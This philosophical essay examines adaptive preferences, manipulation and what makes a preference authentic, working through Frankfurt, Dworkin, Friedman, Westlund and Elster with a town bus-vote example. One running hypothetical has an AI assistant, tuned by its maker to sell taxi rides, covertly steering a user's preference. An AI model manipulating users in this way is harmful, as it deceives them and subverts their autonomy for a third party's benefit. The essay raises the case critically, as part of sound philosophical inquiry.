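# Adaptive preferences, manipulation and the criteria for an authentic preference

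## What gives a preference authority, and what could remove it

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Sellers respond to preferences, economists use them to estimate how much good a policy does, and elections add them up. These practices give a preference a certain authority, meaning a claim to be counted or satisfied because somebody has it. Yet some preferences seem to have less of this authority, or none, because of how they came about. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who have lived with deprivation may learn to want little. Others want what an advertiser, a domineering partner or, more recently, a computer program led them to want.

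Philosophers call preferences like the fox's adaptive, a word they use in two senses. The narrow sense, which goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster, covers preferences that a person unconsciously adjusts to what she believes is available. Writers on poverty and development use the word more broadly, for preferences that people form under deprivation. Both uses are part of the larger question of what makes a preference authentic, that is, the person's own.

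Suppose a town council asks residents whether to restore an evening bus line that the town closed some years ago, and five of them say no. Ana used to want the bus, stopped wanting it after it closed, and does not know why. Ben deliberately trained himself to prefer cycling. Eva grew up where buses were never for people like her. Cara was in favour until a chatbot gave her accurate figures for the cost. Dev's AI assistant, which its maker tuned to sell taxi rides, steered him away from the bus without his noticing.

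The five answers on the council's form are identical. Many people would feel that they should not all carry the same weight, but turning that feeling into a rule is much harder.

### Preference, desire and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, so Ben can prefer a bicycle without thinking that bicycles are better for everyone. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a desire has a single object.

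On one natural view, desires are more basic than preferences, which only reflect the relative strength of desires. *Desires and Preferences* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, spells this out. If a person's desire for X has the weight |X|, she prefers X to Y exactly when |X| is greater than |Y|. This implies that nobody could prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because no three numbers can each exceed the next in a circle. But people do seem to have such circular preferences, and the usual criticism that they are irrational presupposes that they are possible.

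Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) sets out the two dominant answers: a desire is a state that moves a person to act, or it is a positive evaluation of something. If Dev's new liking for taxis only moves him to act, he might come to regard it as he would a craving, but if it is a view about what is worth having, discounting it comes much closer to discounting his judgement.

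Values are what a person judges to be worth caring about, and they can differ from both desires and preferences. A smoker may desire a cigarette and prefer smoking it to going without, yet value her health more. She may also wish that she did not prefer smoking. That wish is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, while her preference for smoking over abstaining is a first-order one. Ben's wish to be someone who likes cycling, which he acted on, was also a second-order preference.

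All this assumes that preferences are states of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them through choices, with no reference to the mind. On that definition there would be little to say about the five residents except that they ticked the same box. Anyone who thinks their answers differ in authority has to treat a preference as a mental state that lies behind the tick and has a history.

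### Three reasons to defer

One reason to give weight to people's preferences is welfare, since a preference shows what is good for the person who has it. Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. Few defend this for every preference, because people have misinformed and self-defeating wishes. The usual response is either to filter out some preferences, which philosophers also call laundering, or to refine them by replacing a person's actual preferences with the ones she would have under better conditions. Richard Arneson describes these as the preferences she would reach through thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. If other people decide which of her preferences to filter out, however, they are close to deciding what is good for her. Refining is difficult because it is hard to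 find out what she would want under Arneson's conditions.

People also have preferences about other people, justice and tradition. Cara may have been thinking of the town's budget when she changed her mind, and hardly at all of her own evenings. If so, there is nothing wrong with her "no", but it is poor evidence of what is good for her.

Another reason to give a preference authority is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulation or distortion. Self-government is a reason to respect bad decisions as well as good ones. John Stuart Mill thought a man's way of laying out his life was best because it was his own, whether or not it was best in itself. Self-government applies most directly to how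 each resident gets home at night. No single resident can govern a shared matter such as a bus line. Some democratic theorists, including Carol Gould, extend self-government to such matters by giving everyone an equal voice. Critics point out that whoever loses the vote then lives under an arrangement that others chose, so strictly speaking, self-government would require unanimity.

The remaining reason avoids this trouble because it rests on equality. Peter Singer argues that when people disagree about a shared arrangement, each of them in effect claims to be dictator over it, and an equal say is a fair compromise among those claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives another version. People are biased and fallible about their own interests and other people's, and they have an interest in seeing that others treat them as equals, which an equal vote lets them do.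 Since this argument assumes that voters often get things wrong, it would be odd if a voter forfeited her say by being wrong about her own good. Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) rests the case for democracy on social equality, and denies that it lies either in giving people what they want or in self-government. If Kolodny is right, the equal-say reason could hold even if the other two failed completely.

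The three reasons do not always apply to the same preference. Suppose a resident says no because she misread the plan and thinks the bus would run past her bedroom window until dawn. Her answer is almost no evidence of what is good for her, but it is still her own and counts as one vote. Now suppose a hypnotist implants a love of cycling in her neighbour, who becomes fitter and happier for it. Satisfying that preference is good for him, but it is hard to call it self-government. Someone in the next town may have a well-informed, authentic preference about the line but no vote on it.

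One common defence of voting mixes these reasons and is more fragile than the plain equal-say argument. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) treats votes as evidence about the correct decision. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and votes independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. An assistant that steered thousands of residents the way Dev's assistant steered him would break the independence assumption. A chatbot that gave everyone the same accurate figures might also break it, even while making each voter more competent.

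Whether a particular preference is autonomous is also a separate question from whether the person is. A smoker who cannot quit lacks autonomy over her smoking but is still an autonomous adult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, an adult above some basic threshold is owed respect for her decisions even when others know that outside pressure is influencing her. Overriding her might still be justified, but something is lost even if the preference she is acting on is shown to be defective.

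### Four places to look for a defect

Proposals for what disqualifies a preference fall into four groups. Some are based on present endorsement, meaning whether the person accepts the preference when she reflects on it. The best-known example is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, on which a desire is one's own when a higher-order desire backs it. Others are based on the process that produced the preference, as in Elster's discussion of the fox. A third group is based on the surrounding conditions, such as how many real options the person has and how much power she has over her own life. The last group is based on content, meaning what the preference is for.

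Philosophers of autonomy often distinguish procedural theories from substantive ones. Procedural theories set no limits on what an autonomous person may want, and require only that she reflected, or could reflect, on her motives in the right way. Substantive theories build some values into autonomy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes strong and weak versions of these. Strong versions limit the content of preferences directly, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave. Weak versions set no direct limits on content but require a certain attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect. Tests of endorsement are procedural, and so are most tests of origin.

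Theories of autonomy disagree about the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, giving little weight to her own friendships. She is not torn about any of this, so on Frankfurt's account she seems to be autonomous, because she identifies with her deference wholeheartedly. A strong substantive theorist says that a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous, however content she is. Marina Oshana, who looks at surrounding conditions, would ask whether the wife has actual power over the choices that shape her life. A theorist who judges preferences by their origin would need to know how she became deferential, which Hill's description leaves open.

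Critics of procedural accounts say that oppression can taint a person's reflection as thoroughly as her everyday wants, while critics of substantive accounts say that these accounts reserve autonomy for people whose way of life the theorist already approves of. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know well that this limits their education and movement, but they also name benefits, including their standing among other Muslim women. Calling them dupes seems to ignore what they say. Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. All five residents meet this thin standard, including Dev, since nobody coerced him. The standard is useful for keeping the state out of people's lives, but less so for a council that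 suspects something has gone wrong.

Tests of surrounding conditions also divide into causal and constitutive views. On a causal view, bad conditions are a problem because they stunt a person's capacity to reflect and choose, so the council would need to know what Eva's childhood did to her. On a constitutive view, decent conditions are part of autonomy, so Eva lacks autonomy if she has too few options, however well she reasons.

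### Paternalism

The usual objection to discounting someone's preference is that doing so is paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for X to act paternalistically towards Y by doing Z: Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does Z without Y's consent, and X does Z only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Whether an act is paternalistic therefore depends heavily on its motive. A council that restores the bus over Eva's "no" treats her paternalistically if it does so because she would be better off with it, but not if it does so because night-shift nurses need to get home.

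It is less clear that discounting an answer on a form interferes with anyone's liberty, and Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, under which interfering with a person's decision-making for her own good counts as paternalism if it is done in a way that is contrary or indifferent to her values, preferences or desires. By that definition, a filter (a rule that excludes some preferences before anyone counts them) looks much more like paternalism.

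Paternalists also differ in how far they would go. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a broken bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to make sure that he knows the bridge is broken and is acting voluntarily, and would then let him cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. A separate distinction is between weak paternalists, who interfere when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, and strong paternalists, who think the ends themselves can be mistaken. A weak paternalist might, for example, interfere when someone who cares more about safety than convenience doesn't wear a seatbelt. Tests of content are uncomfortably close to strong paternalism, because whoever applies one has to judge which ends a person could not authentically have. Tests of origin and endorsement seem to avoid this, which is much of their appeal.

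### Every preference has causes

No account, whichever of the four places it looks in, can treat Ana's, Eva's and Dev's answers as suspect just because something outside them produced those answers, since the same is true of everybody's answers. People even reflect in a native language they did not choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* quotes Mill, who counted a person's desires as his own even though his culture had "developed and modified" them. If having an outside cause removed a preference's authority, no preference would have any, including the council's preference for discounting some of the others.

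Influence is no better as a criterion, because all five people were influenced. Cara and Dev both changed their minds because of a machine, and Ana and Ben both turned away from the bus after the same closure. Eva's upbringing influenced her, as the other four were influenced by theirs.

Perhaps the relevant distinction is between influences that work through beliefs and influences that work on values directly. Cara's case fits a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an option's desirability is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. If restoring a cheap line is worth 10 to Cara, restoring an expensive one is worth −6, and leaving it closed is worth 0, and she at first puts the chance that the line would be cheap at 0.8, then restoring it scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8, and she says yes. The chatbot's figures convince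 her that it would be expensive, the score drops to −6, and she says no. Her values have not changed, because she already preferred to leave the line closed on the supposition that it was expensive.

That makes Cara look safe, but the line does not hold. A liar also works through beliefs, and so could an assistant that passed on only the true facts that favour taxis. In the other direction, people's tastes mature, and most adults would not want back the favourite activities they had at six. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even fashion, addiction and the effects of marketing can be explained by changes in information, prices and income, with the underlying preferences left intact. If they were right, Dev's case would be the same sort of case as Cara's. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives some reason to doubt that every change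 fits this mould.)

Autonomy also can't require a person to step back from all her attachments and choose them afresh, because nobody can do that. The liberal philosopher Will Kymlicka requires only that she be able to judge and possibly reject any particular practice, one at a time. John Christman instead asks whether she feels alienated from the features of herself that she cannot change. Both proposals accept most people's preferences as autonomous, as any plausible account must, since an account on which most adults are not autonomous would also strip them of their protection against paternalism. But Ana, Eva and Dev are at ease with their answers, not alienated from them, and Dev may be at ease because he was steered. Anyone who wants to disregard his answer therefore has to explain what his assistant did that Cara's chatbot, Ben's training and an ordinary upbringing did not, and which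 of the three reasons for deferring to him that difference removes.

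## The endorsement account, from 1971

One way to look for the difference is to set aside the assistant, the chatbot and the closure, and ask each resident whether, on reflection, she is content to want what she wants. The theory behind that question comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, in which he tried to say what separates persons from other creatures. His answer was the structure of the will: people have desires about their own desires. He rejected the usual answer, rationality, because he thought a creature could be rational without being a person.

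### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt's account, which lecture notes from Pomona College follow closely, starts from the idea that desires come in orders, as preferences do. People have many first-order desires, such as to smoke a cigarette or to stay at home, and cannot act on them all. The ones that move a person to act make up her will. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order one, and it need not include a wish to act on that first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. When a person wants a desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

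Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals, small children and some adults are wantons. They may be clever at getting what they want, but they do not care which of their desires they act on.

He then compares three addicts with the same physical craving. The unwilling addict wishes he did not want the drug, fights the craving and loses. The wanton addict may also have desires that conflict with his craving, but he has no view about which should prevail. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would do what he could to restore it if it began to fade. All three take the drug, so an economist who recorded only their choices could not tell them apart. But the unwilling addict can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

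The willing addict is the more instructive case for the council. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on. But he does not have free will, because he would have acted on the craving even if he had hated it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes his will as reflecting his second-order volitions without being a function of them. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon adds that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug, even though his craving and his wish agree only by coincidence. One could therefore ask whether a person endorses a preference, or ask the harder question of whether her endorsement helps to sustain it. People who use Frankfurt's idea as a test of authenticity usually ask only the first question.

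The test spares officials from deciding which ways of life are acceptable, and it does not require anyone to show that a preference is free of outside causes. Frankfurt's theory is neutral about determinism, and on his view a person may be caused to want the will she has. It does not matter to him where the desire came from.

### Dworkin's version

Gerald Dworkin turned the endorsement account into a theory of autonomy. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) quotes his 1988 definition, which describes autonomy as a person's second-order capacity to reflect critically on her first-order preferences, desires and wishes, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of her higher-order preferences and values.

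Because Dworkin defines autonomy as a capacity, a resident who has never thought about buses can still be autonomous about them, as long as she could reflect and act on the result. Ben used the capacity when he trained himself to like cycling. Read literally, the definition only requires that a person be able to *try* to change her desires, so the unwilling addict seems to meet it, although for Frankfurt he is the standard example of someone whose will is not free.

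Frankfurt and Dworkin were both looking for the kind of freedom that deserves protection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their insight was that a decision deserves protection when it is rooted in a person's own values and commitments. On this view, others may have less reason to defer to someone who gives in to temptation against his better judgement than to someone whose considered choice they dislike.

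The account depends heavily on what it means to identify with a desire, and Gary Watson and Irving Thalberg complained in the 1970s that the notion was too vague to support a theory. John Christman describes a dilemma in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of the debate. If identifying with a desire means merely acknowledging that one has it, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, nobody is autonomous with respect to a trait she dislikes in herself, and an autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Frankfurt later denied that approval was necessary. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his view is that a person can identify with a desire she does not endorse or thinks trivial. This avoids the problem of perfection, but he still needs a condition stronger than acknowledgement and weaker than approval,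 and "acceptance", the natural word for it, is imprecise.

### Why the higher-order wants should count for more

Suppose Ben's preference for cycling is his own because he wants to have it. This second-order want is also a state of mind with its own causes, and if it is to give the preference authority, it presumably has to be Ben's own too. By the same test, it is his own only if he has a third-order want that backs it and is also his own, and so on. Ben would then need an endless series of wants, which nobody has. If the series stops at the second-order want, that want has no backing, and it is hard to see how it can give the preference an authority that it lacks itself. If the second-order want is Ben's own for some other reason, that reason is the real test of authenticity, and it may be possible to apply it directly to the preference, without the hierarchy.

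Frankfurt had anticipated part of this. He conceded in 1971 that there is no theoretical limit to the series, but said that a person can end it by making a "decisive commitment" to one of her first-order desires. Watson replied in 1975 that this amounts to an arbitrary refusal to continue the series, in a passage Peeters quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He also asked what gives higher-order volitions "any special relation to 'oneself'". Thalberg raised a similar question in 1978. A man who enjoys pop songs may wish that he preferred opera, and it isn't clear why the wish should represent him better than the enjoyment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's reflective judgements about themselves are often rationalisations or self-deception.

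People put considerable effort into working out what they are really like and whether they can do anything about it, as Frankfurt (2005) observes, and they seem to be the only creatures that can take themselves seriously in this way. A higher-order want that comes out of this effort has a claim to represent the person, but because of the effort rather than because the want is higher-order. The man who wishes he liked opera may have picked up the wish at a dinner party, in which case it has no better claim to represent him than his liking for the songs.

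In a 1987 article, Frankfurt tried to explain why stopping need not be arbitrary. He now said that a commitment is decisive if a person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. He calls this wholeheartedness. He compares her to someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the total more than once, and then stops. She could keep checking for ever, but she has a reason not to. She may be wrong, as may anyone who stops deliberating.

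The philosopher Adrian Piper argues that a person cannot simply decide whether any questions remain about something, and that lacking the stamina for more self-examination does not give authority to the desires at which she gave up. Her objection works well if the commitment is a bare decision to stop checking, as Frankfurt is interpreted in the MIT notes. It works less well if the commitment rests on a belief that more checking would change nothing, because then the person has grounds for stopping. Still, the comparison with arithmetic makes Frankfurt's account look stronger than it is. A column of figures has a correct total, and agreement between repeated checks is evidence that one has found it. If a person checks her attachment to cycling five times and finds it each time, she has good evidence that she is attached to cycling, but she has not learned whether the attachment is authentic.

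So wholeheartedness stops the regress, as Peeters also concludes, but only by relying on the person's own sense that the matter is closed. Christman shows that this sense proves little. A hypnotist could implant a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after the victim learns about the hypnosis. The victim would have no reservations and no wish to inquire further. It is hard to believe that she is autonomous, and if she is not, wholehearted identification is not enough for autonomy.

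The account also creates a problem for people who are torn. In 1971 Frankfurt wrote that a conflict among second-order desires, if it is so severe that someone cannot identify with any of his first-order desires, "destroys him as a person". Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were both more conservative and more radical. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who has written about mixed-race people, thinks that people who inherit conflicting traditions cannot avoid ambivalence in many decisions, and Marina Oshana makes a similar point about life in a racist society. A council that gave more weight to wholehearted answers would favour residents who had never seen the other side.

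### Friedman's wife and procedural independence

In 1986 Marilyn Friedman gave a counterexample to the hierarchical account. She imagines a woman brought up to believe that a wife should be obedient. The woman hates washing the dishes, wishes she did not hate it, and makes herself do it because her principles require it. On the hierarchical account, the principles represent what she really wants and the reluctance is alien to her, much like the unwilling addict's craving. Friedman thinks this is the wrong way round, because other people trained the principles into her and the reluctance may be the only part that is her own. Colburn agrees that she would be more autonomous if she acted on the reluctance and tried to revise the principles.

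The example is strong because it describes a person whose reflection is working against her, and does not rely on a general doubt about reflection. Frankfurt might fairly reply that she is divided, so she is not wholehearted about obedience either. But if her training worked a little better and the reluctance disappeared, she would be wholehearted and pass the test, though it is hard to believe that losing her last objection to the dishes would make her more autonomous. Friedman's own proposal, that wants of different orders should be integrated without any of them ranking above the rest, has the same difficulty with the woman whose training is complete.

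In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin had already added a condition that bears on this case, which he calls procedural independence. A person is autonomous when she identifies with what motivates her and the process of identification itself meets certain procedural constraints. This requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that improve them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, he means to exclude psychological disturbance and other internal obstacles, as well as manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. A person can still value obedience and be autonomous, provided that she came to accept it on her own.

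This deals with the hypnotist case and gives Dworkin a reason to distrust the principles of the wife in Friedman's example. Thalberg objected that it brings the regress back, because the act of identifying must itself be autonomous, which would require a further act of identifying. The objection succeeds only if the person must certify that her own reflection is independent. If independence is a fact about how her reflection came about, just as whether she was coerced or hypnotized is a fact, no further act is necessary and the regress stops. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural replies to the regress, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural replies, such as Dworkin's.

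Dworkin's strategy also has a drawback, because endorsement alone no longer makes a preference autonomous. Whether Friedman's wife is autonomous now depends on whether her upbringing was "unacceptable", but every child's upbringing shapes the faculties that the child will later use to judge it. Dworkin states what the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable upbringings has to do, but not how to draw it. Until somebody draws it, people will call the wife's upbringing conditioning or education depending on whether they already disapprove or approve of her marriage.

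### The Deferential Wife and answering for oneself

Unlike the wife in Friedman's example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife has no reluctance that somebody could appeal to. She doesn't defer to her husband as part of a bargain in which he defers to her on other matters. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is not a wanton, since she cares a great deal about which of her desires she acts on. She is also wholehearted about her deference, so Frankfurt's reply to the regress makes this case worse for him.

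Susan Babbitt argues that servility has become so habitual that it defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. This explains why consulting the wife's reflection does not help, since no part of her is separate from her servility. But it is a drastic conclusion about an adult who seems to know her own mind. Requiring procedural independence is less drastic, but it helps only if something objectionable happened in her past, and Hill does not say that it did.

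The philosopher Andrea Westlund instead allows that women can freely and authentically commit themselves to norms that subordinate them, provided that they are answerable to others for the commitment. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes this as a social way of treating something as a reason, in which a person is prepared to answer for herself when exchanging reasons with other people. If a friend asks the wife why her husband's career should always come first, and she can only report that he thinks so or change the subject, she is not answering for her deference. She is answering for it if she explains that she thinks a family needs one person to give way, hears the obvious reply, and takes it seriously as a challenge to her. She is equally deferential and content in both cases, but only in the second is she open to challenge from other people.

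This reply fits Hill's case best, because it can distinguish between deferential wives without condemning deference or knowing their histories. It also avoids the regress, since being ready to answer a friend is not another higher-order want. It helps less with the wife in Friedman's example, who may be able to defend her principles well because she has heard the arguments for them since childhood. Nor does it detect skilled manipulation, since a skilled manipulator will supply reasons along with the desire. And it may favour people who are used to arguing, since a shy woman with a considered view of her marriage could do badly in such an exchange.

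Knutzen has a more general objection to Westlund's view, which requires a person to be ready to offer reasons but not to be able to recognise a genuine one. Knutzen argues that autonomy requires some ability to recognise genuine reasons, partly because we hold autonomous people responsible for what they choose. But anyone applying this requirement to residents of a town would first have to decide which reasons are genuine, and much of the appeal of the endorsement account was that it didn't require anyone to make that judgement.

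### Ana, Eva and Dev

Ana has stopped wanting the bus and does not know why. If asked whether she would rather still want it, she may well say no, because it was unpleasant to miss something she could not have, and she has come to like her evenings at home. Her preference then has second-order backing, and she has no reservations about it. She has all the capacities in Dworkin's definition. Nobody manipulated or coerced her, so she probably meets his condition of independence too, unless a change of heart she cannot explain counts as an internal obstacle. She can also answer for her view by pointing out that the buses were always late and there was little to do in town. The fox could have answered for his in the same way, by saying that the grapes were sour.

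Eva's case is closer to that of the wife in Friedman's example after her training is complete. Eva does not want the bus, and she does not wish that she wanted it, because the childhood that gave her the preference also gave her the sense of her place by which she judges it. She easily passes Frankfurt's test. Westlund's test depends on how Eva would respond to a neighbour who said that the bus was for her too, and she might give a perfectly good account of how her family has always managed. Dworkin could object to her upbringing if it was unacceptable conditioning, but growing up among people who do not take buses is very ordinary, and he would have to say what was wrong with it.

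Dev likes taxis, is happy to like them, and can list their advantages, several of which he learned from his assistant. He resembles the willing addict, except that the assistant may have produced his approval as well as his desire. Because a taste for taxis is not a craving, his preference might not survive if he stopped endorsing it. If he decided that he ought to take the bus, he might manage the change within a week. In that case he can change his will, which the willing addict cannot do, and he meets even Frankfurt's stricter notion of a free will.

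Procedural independence is the only condition that plausibly excludes him, since his assistant, which its maker tuned, looks like a manipulator. To apply it, the council would have to find out how the assistant worked on him, which questioning him about his present attitudes could not reveal. It would also have to explain why the assistant subverted his critical faculties while Cara's chatbot improved hers. In Ana's case the council would have no manipulator to investigate, because the town withdrew a timetable and she got used to the change.

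## Sour grapes, from 1982

Jon Elster wrote about changes of mind like Ana's, which nobody set out to bring about, in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*. A slightly different version became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He criticized utilitarianism, the theory that the best arrangement is the one that does most for people's welfare, and in particular the practice of measuring welfare by how far people get what they want.

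### The fox and the utilitarian

The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he will never get any. A utilitarian would conclude that it does not matter if he gets none, since he thinks they are sour. In the 1982 essay, Elster says it is difficult to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by pointing to a preference formed this way. He asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of justice if the limits on what people can have may already have shaped their wants.

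Suppose that before the closure an evening out by bus was worth 6 to Ana and an evening at home was worth 2, so closing the line left her 4 worse off. A year later she rates the bus at 1 and home still at 2. If the council now calculates how restoring the line would affect her, it finds a loss of 1. If everyone in town adapted as she did, the council could close any service, wait a year, and find that the residents agreed with the closure.

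Elster thinks this is a problem for every variety of utilitarianism, because they all start from the wants people have. This holds whether the theory adds up people's welfare or averages it, and whether it measures the strength of their wants or only ranks them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, separates two complaints. The first is that if people's wants adapted without limit, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so the theory could not guide a choice between policies. The second is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

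A utilitarian could dispute the second complaint. La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster prints at the start of the chapter *Sour grapes*, ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. If Ana can't have the bus, it is probably good for her to stop missing it. But the council decides whether she can have it, so the council can't treat the closure as a fact of nature that she has sensibly adjusted to.

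### A drive behind the fox's back

Wanting something one can't have is unpleasant. Elster thinks people have a drive to reduce this sort of tension, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and that the drive can bring a person's wants into line with what she believes is available. As Elster puts it, the drive operates behind the fox's back. The fox does not decide to stop wanting the grapes, and he would not give "I can't reach them" as his reason.

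Holton notes that the fable is a slightly awkward illustration, because the fox is mistaken about the grapes. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would not be wrong about anything. The difference matters in practice, since handing him a grape could correct the mistake, whereas there may be nothing to correct in a changed taste. When Ana says that the buses were always late, the council can check the old timetables, but it can't check her remark that she likes her evenings at home. Another epigraph to Elster's chapter, by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, draws a similar line. According to Kolm, the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of relying on an illusion about the grapes.

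Buddhists and Stoics deliberately try to fit their wants to the world, which Elster calls character planning. Ben did this when he trained himself to prefer cycling. Elster regards it as good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the way that sour grapes are. He also thinks it has limits, and he admits in his preface that he had earlier applied the idea too enthusiastically. People can't reach some states of mind by aiming at them directly, as insomniacs find when they try to fall asleep. Ben could hardly have come to prefer cycling overnight just by deciding to. He had to cycle to work for a winter and hope that he would come to like it. So a planner may well depend on the same gradual adjustment that changed Ana, except that he chose to expose himself to it.

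Elster also distinguishes sour grapes from manipulation, in which someone shapes another person's wants to serve his own purposes. Contented subjects are convenient for a ruler, but they may have talked themselves into contentment without his help.

Precommitment is also different from sour grapes. Ulysses, tied to the mast, still wants to go to the Sirens but has made sure that he can't, whereas the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't get them. Real cases can combine several of these mechanisms. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin 1991) discusses Elster's example of a soldier who asks for a transfer to the front. The soldier commits himself to facing danger, and he may also hope that combat will make him braver, in which case he is using adaptation for character planning.

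Learning and addiction can also change what people want, and it is hard to tell from the result which one was responsible. Suppose a farmer who once worked in the city goes back to the countryside because he misses it. He may be an informed judge of both ways of life, or he may be addicted to the one he grew up with. Mongin reports that Elster classifies changes partly by whether they are reversible, and that learning and habit can both be irreversible. Reversibility is more useful for telling learning from sour grapes. If the council ran the bus free for a trial month and Ana soon rode it every Thursday, it would be hard to believe that the closure had taught her something about buses. If she tried it twice and went back to staying at home, she might have discovered that she likes staying at home, or she might have formed a habit.

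Wants can also move away from what is available. Elster's example is a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that this man can leave either city whenever he likes, so his options never change, and his wants depend on where he is. The point applies to Ana as well. She may have lost interest in the bus because she could not have it, or she may have come to like evenings at home because she was spending them there. In the second case, she would have come to like them just as much if the bus had still been running and she had stayed in to look after a puppy.

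### Overshooting, downgrading and the freedom to do otherwise

Elster mentions two signs that might distinguish sour grapes from character planning. First, the adaptation in sour grapes tends to change a person's wants more than her situation requires. The fox only needs to stop caring about the grapes, but he ends up despising them, whereas a character planner can try to match his wants exactly to what is possible for him. Second, adaptation usually downgrades the option that is out of reach, while planning upgrades the options that remain.

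Mongin finds the claim about overshooting interesting, but he notes that Elster does not test it and that mixed cases like the soldier's would complicate a test. He also points out that the claim about downgrading is hard to express in ordinary utility theory. Suppose Ana downgrades the bus, so that her figures go from 6 for the bus and 2 for home to 1 and 2. Ben begins with the same figures, with cycling in place of home, but he upgrades cycling and ends with 6 for the bus and 7 for cycling. His final figures are Ana's with 5 added to each, and adding the same amount to every figure makes no difference because utility theory has no absolute zero point. By that theory they have ended up with the same preferences, although it is natural to say that Ben gained something to enjoy and Ana lost something.

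Another of Elster's tests is whether a person is free to do otherwise. If she wants to do something, and knows that she is free both to do it and not to do it, a lack of alternatives can't be what made her want it. Elster suggests that her freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that meet all these conditions. If freedom were only the ability to do what one wants, people could free themselves by wanting less, as Isaiah Berlin had pointed out, and Ana would be as free after the closure as she was before it.

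This test rules out only sour grapes, since a hypnotist may have implanted a want that the person is free to act on or not. A want can also fail the test without being adaptive. For example, no evening bus runs at present, so none of the five residents is free to take one, but some of them might not want to even if one did.

Elster's worry about freedom has long concerned theorists who measure how free people are by how they value their options. Some of them would remedy the problem by using the preferences it would be reasonable to have. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that no remedy is necessary, because a person's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option matters to her self-expression. On this view, Ana might prefer her evenings at home but also prefer choosing to stay in over having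 to. If so, the closure made her less free by her own standards. That depends on her still wanting a choice after she has adapted, and it is not obvious that people always do.

### Autonomy as what is left over

Elster objects to sour grapes because they undermine autonomy, so he needs to explain what autonomy is. He starts from a thin theory of rationality, which requires only that a person's beliefs and desires be consistent. He wants a stronger standard, but not one so strong that her beliefs must be true and her desires good. He therefore requires that her beliefs rest on the available evidence and that her desires be autonomous.

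But he did not find a definition of autonomy that satisfied him. He considered pointing to people who seem to control how they form their desires, and defining autonomous desires as those a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified. He rejected both and settled for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", what remains after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms produced.

Colburn argues that Elster's definition is circular. It defines autonomy as what remains after excluding a list of bad mechanisms, but sour grapes are on the list because they undermine autonomy. Anyone who thought sour grapes were harmless could leave them off and call what then remained autonomy, and Elster would have no independent standard with which to object. He could still say that some mechanisms are uncontroversially bad and that people might discover what autonomy is by looking at the desires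 that are left. Colburn accepts that this is possible in principle, but it requires an explanation of why the mechanisms are bad that does not depend on knowing what autonomy is, and Elster has not given one.

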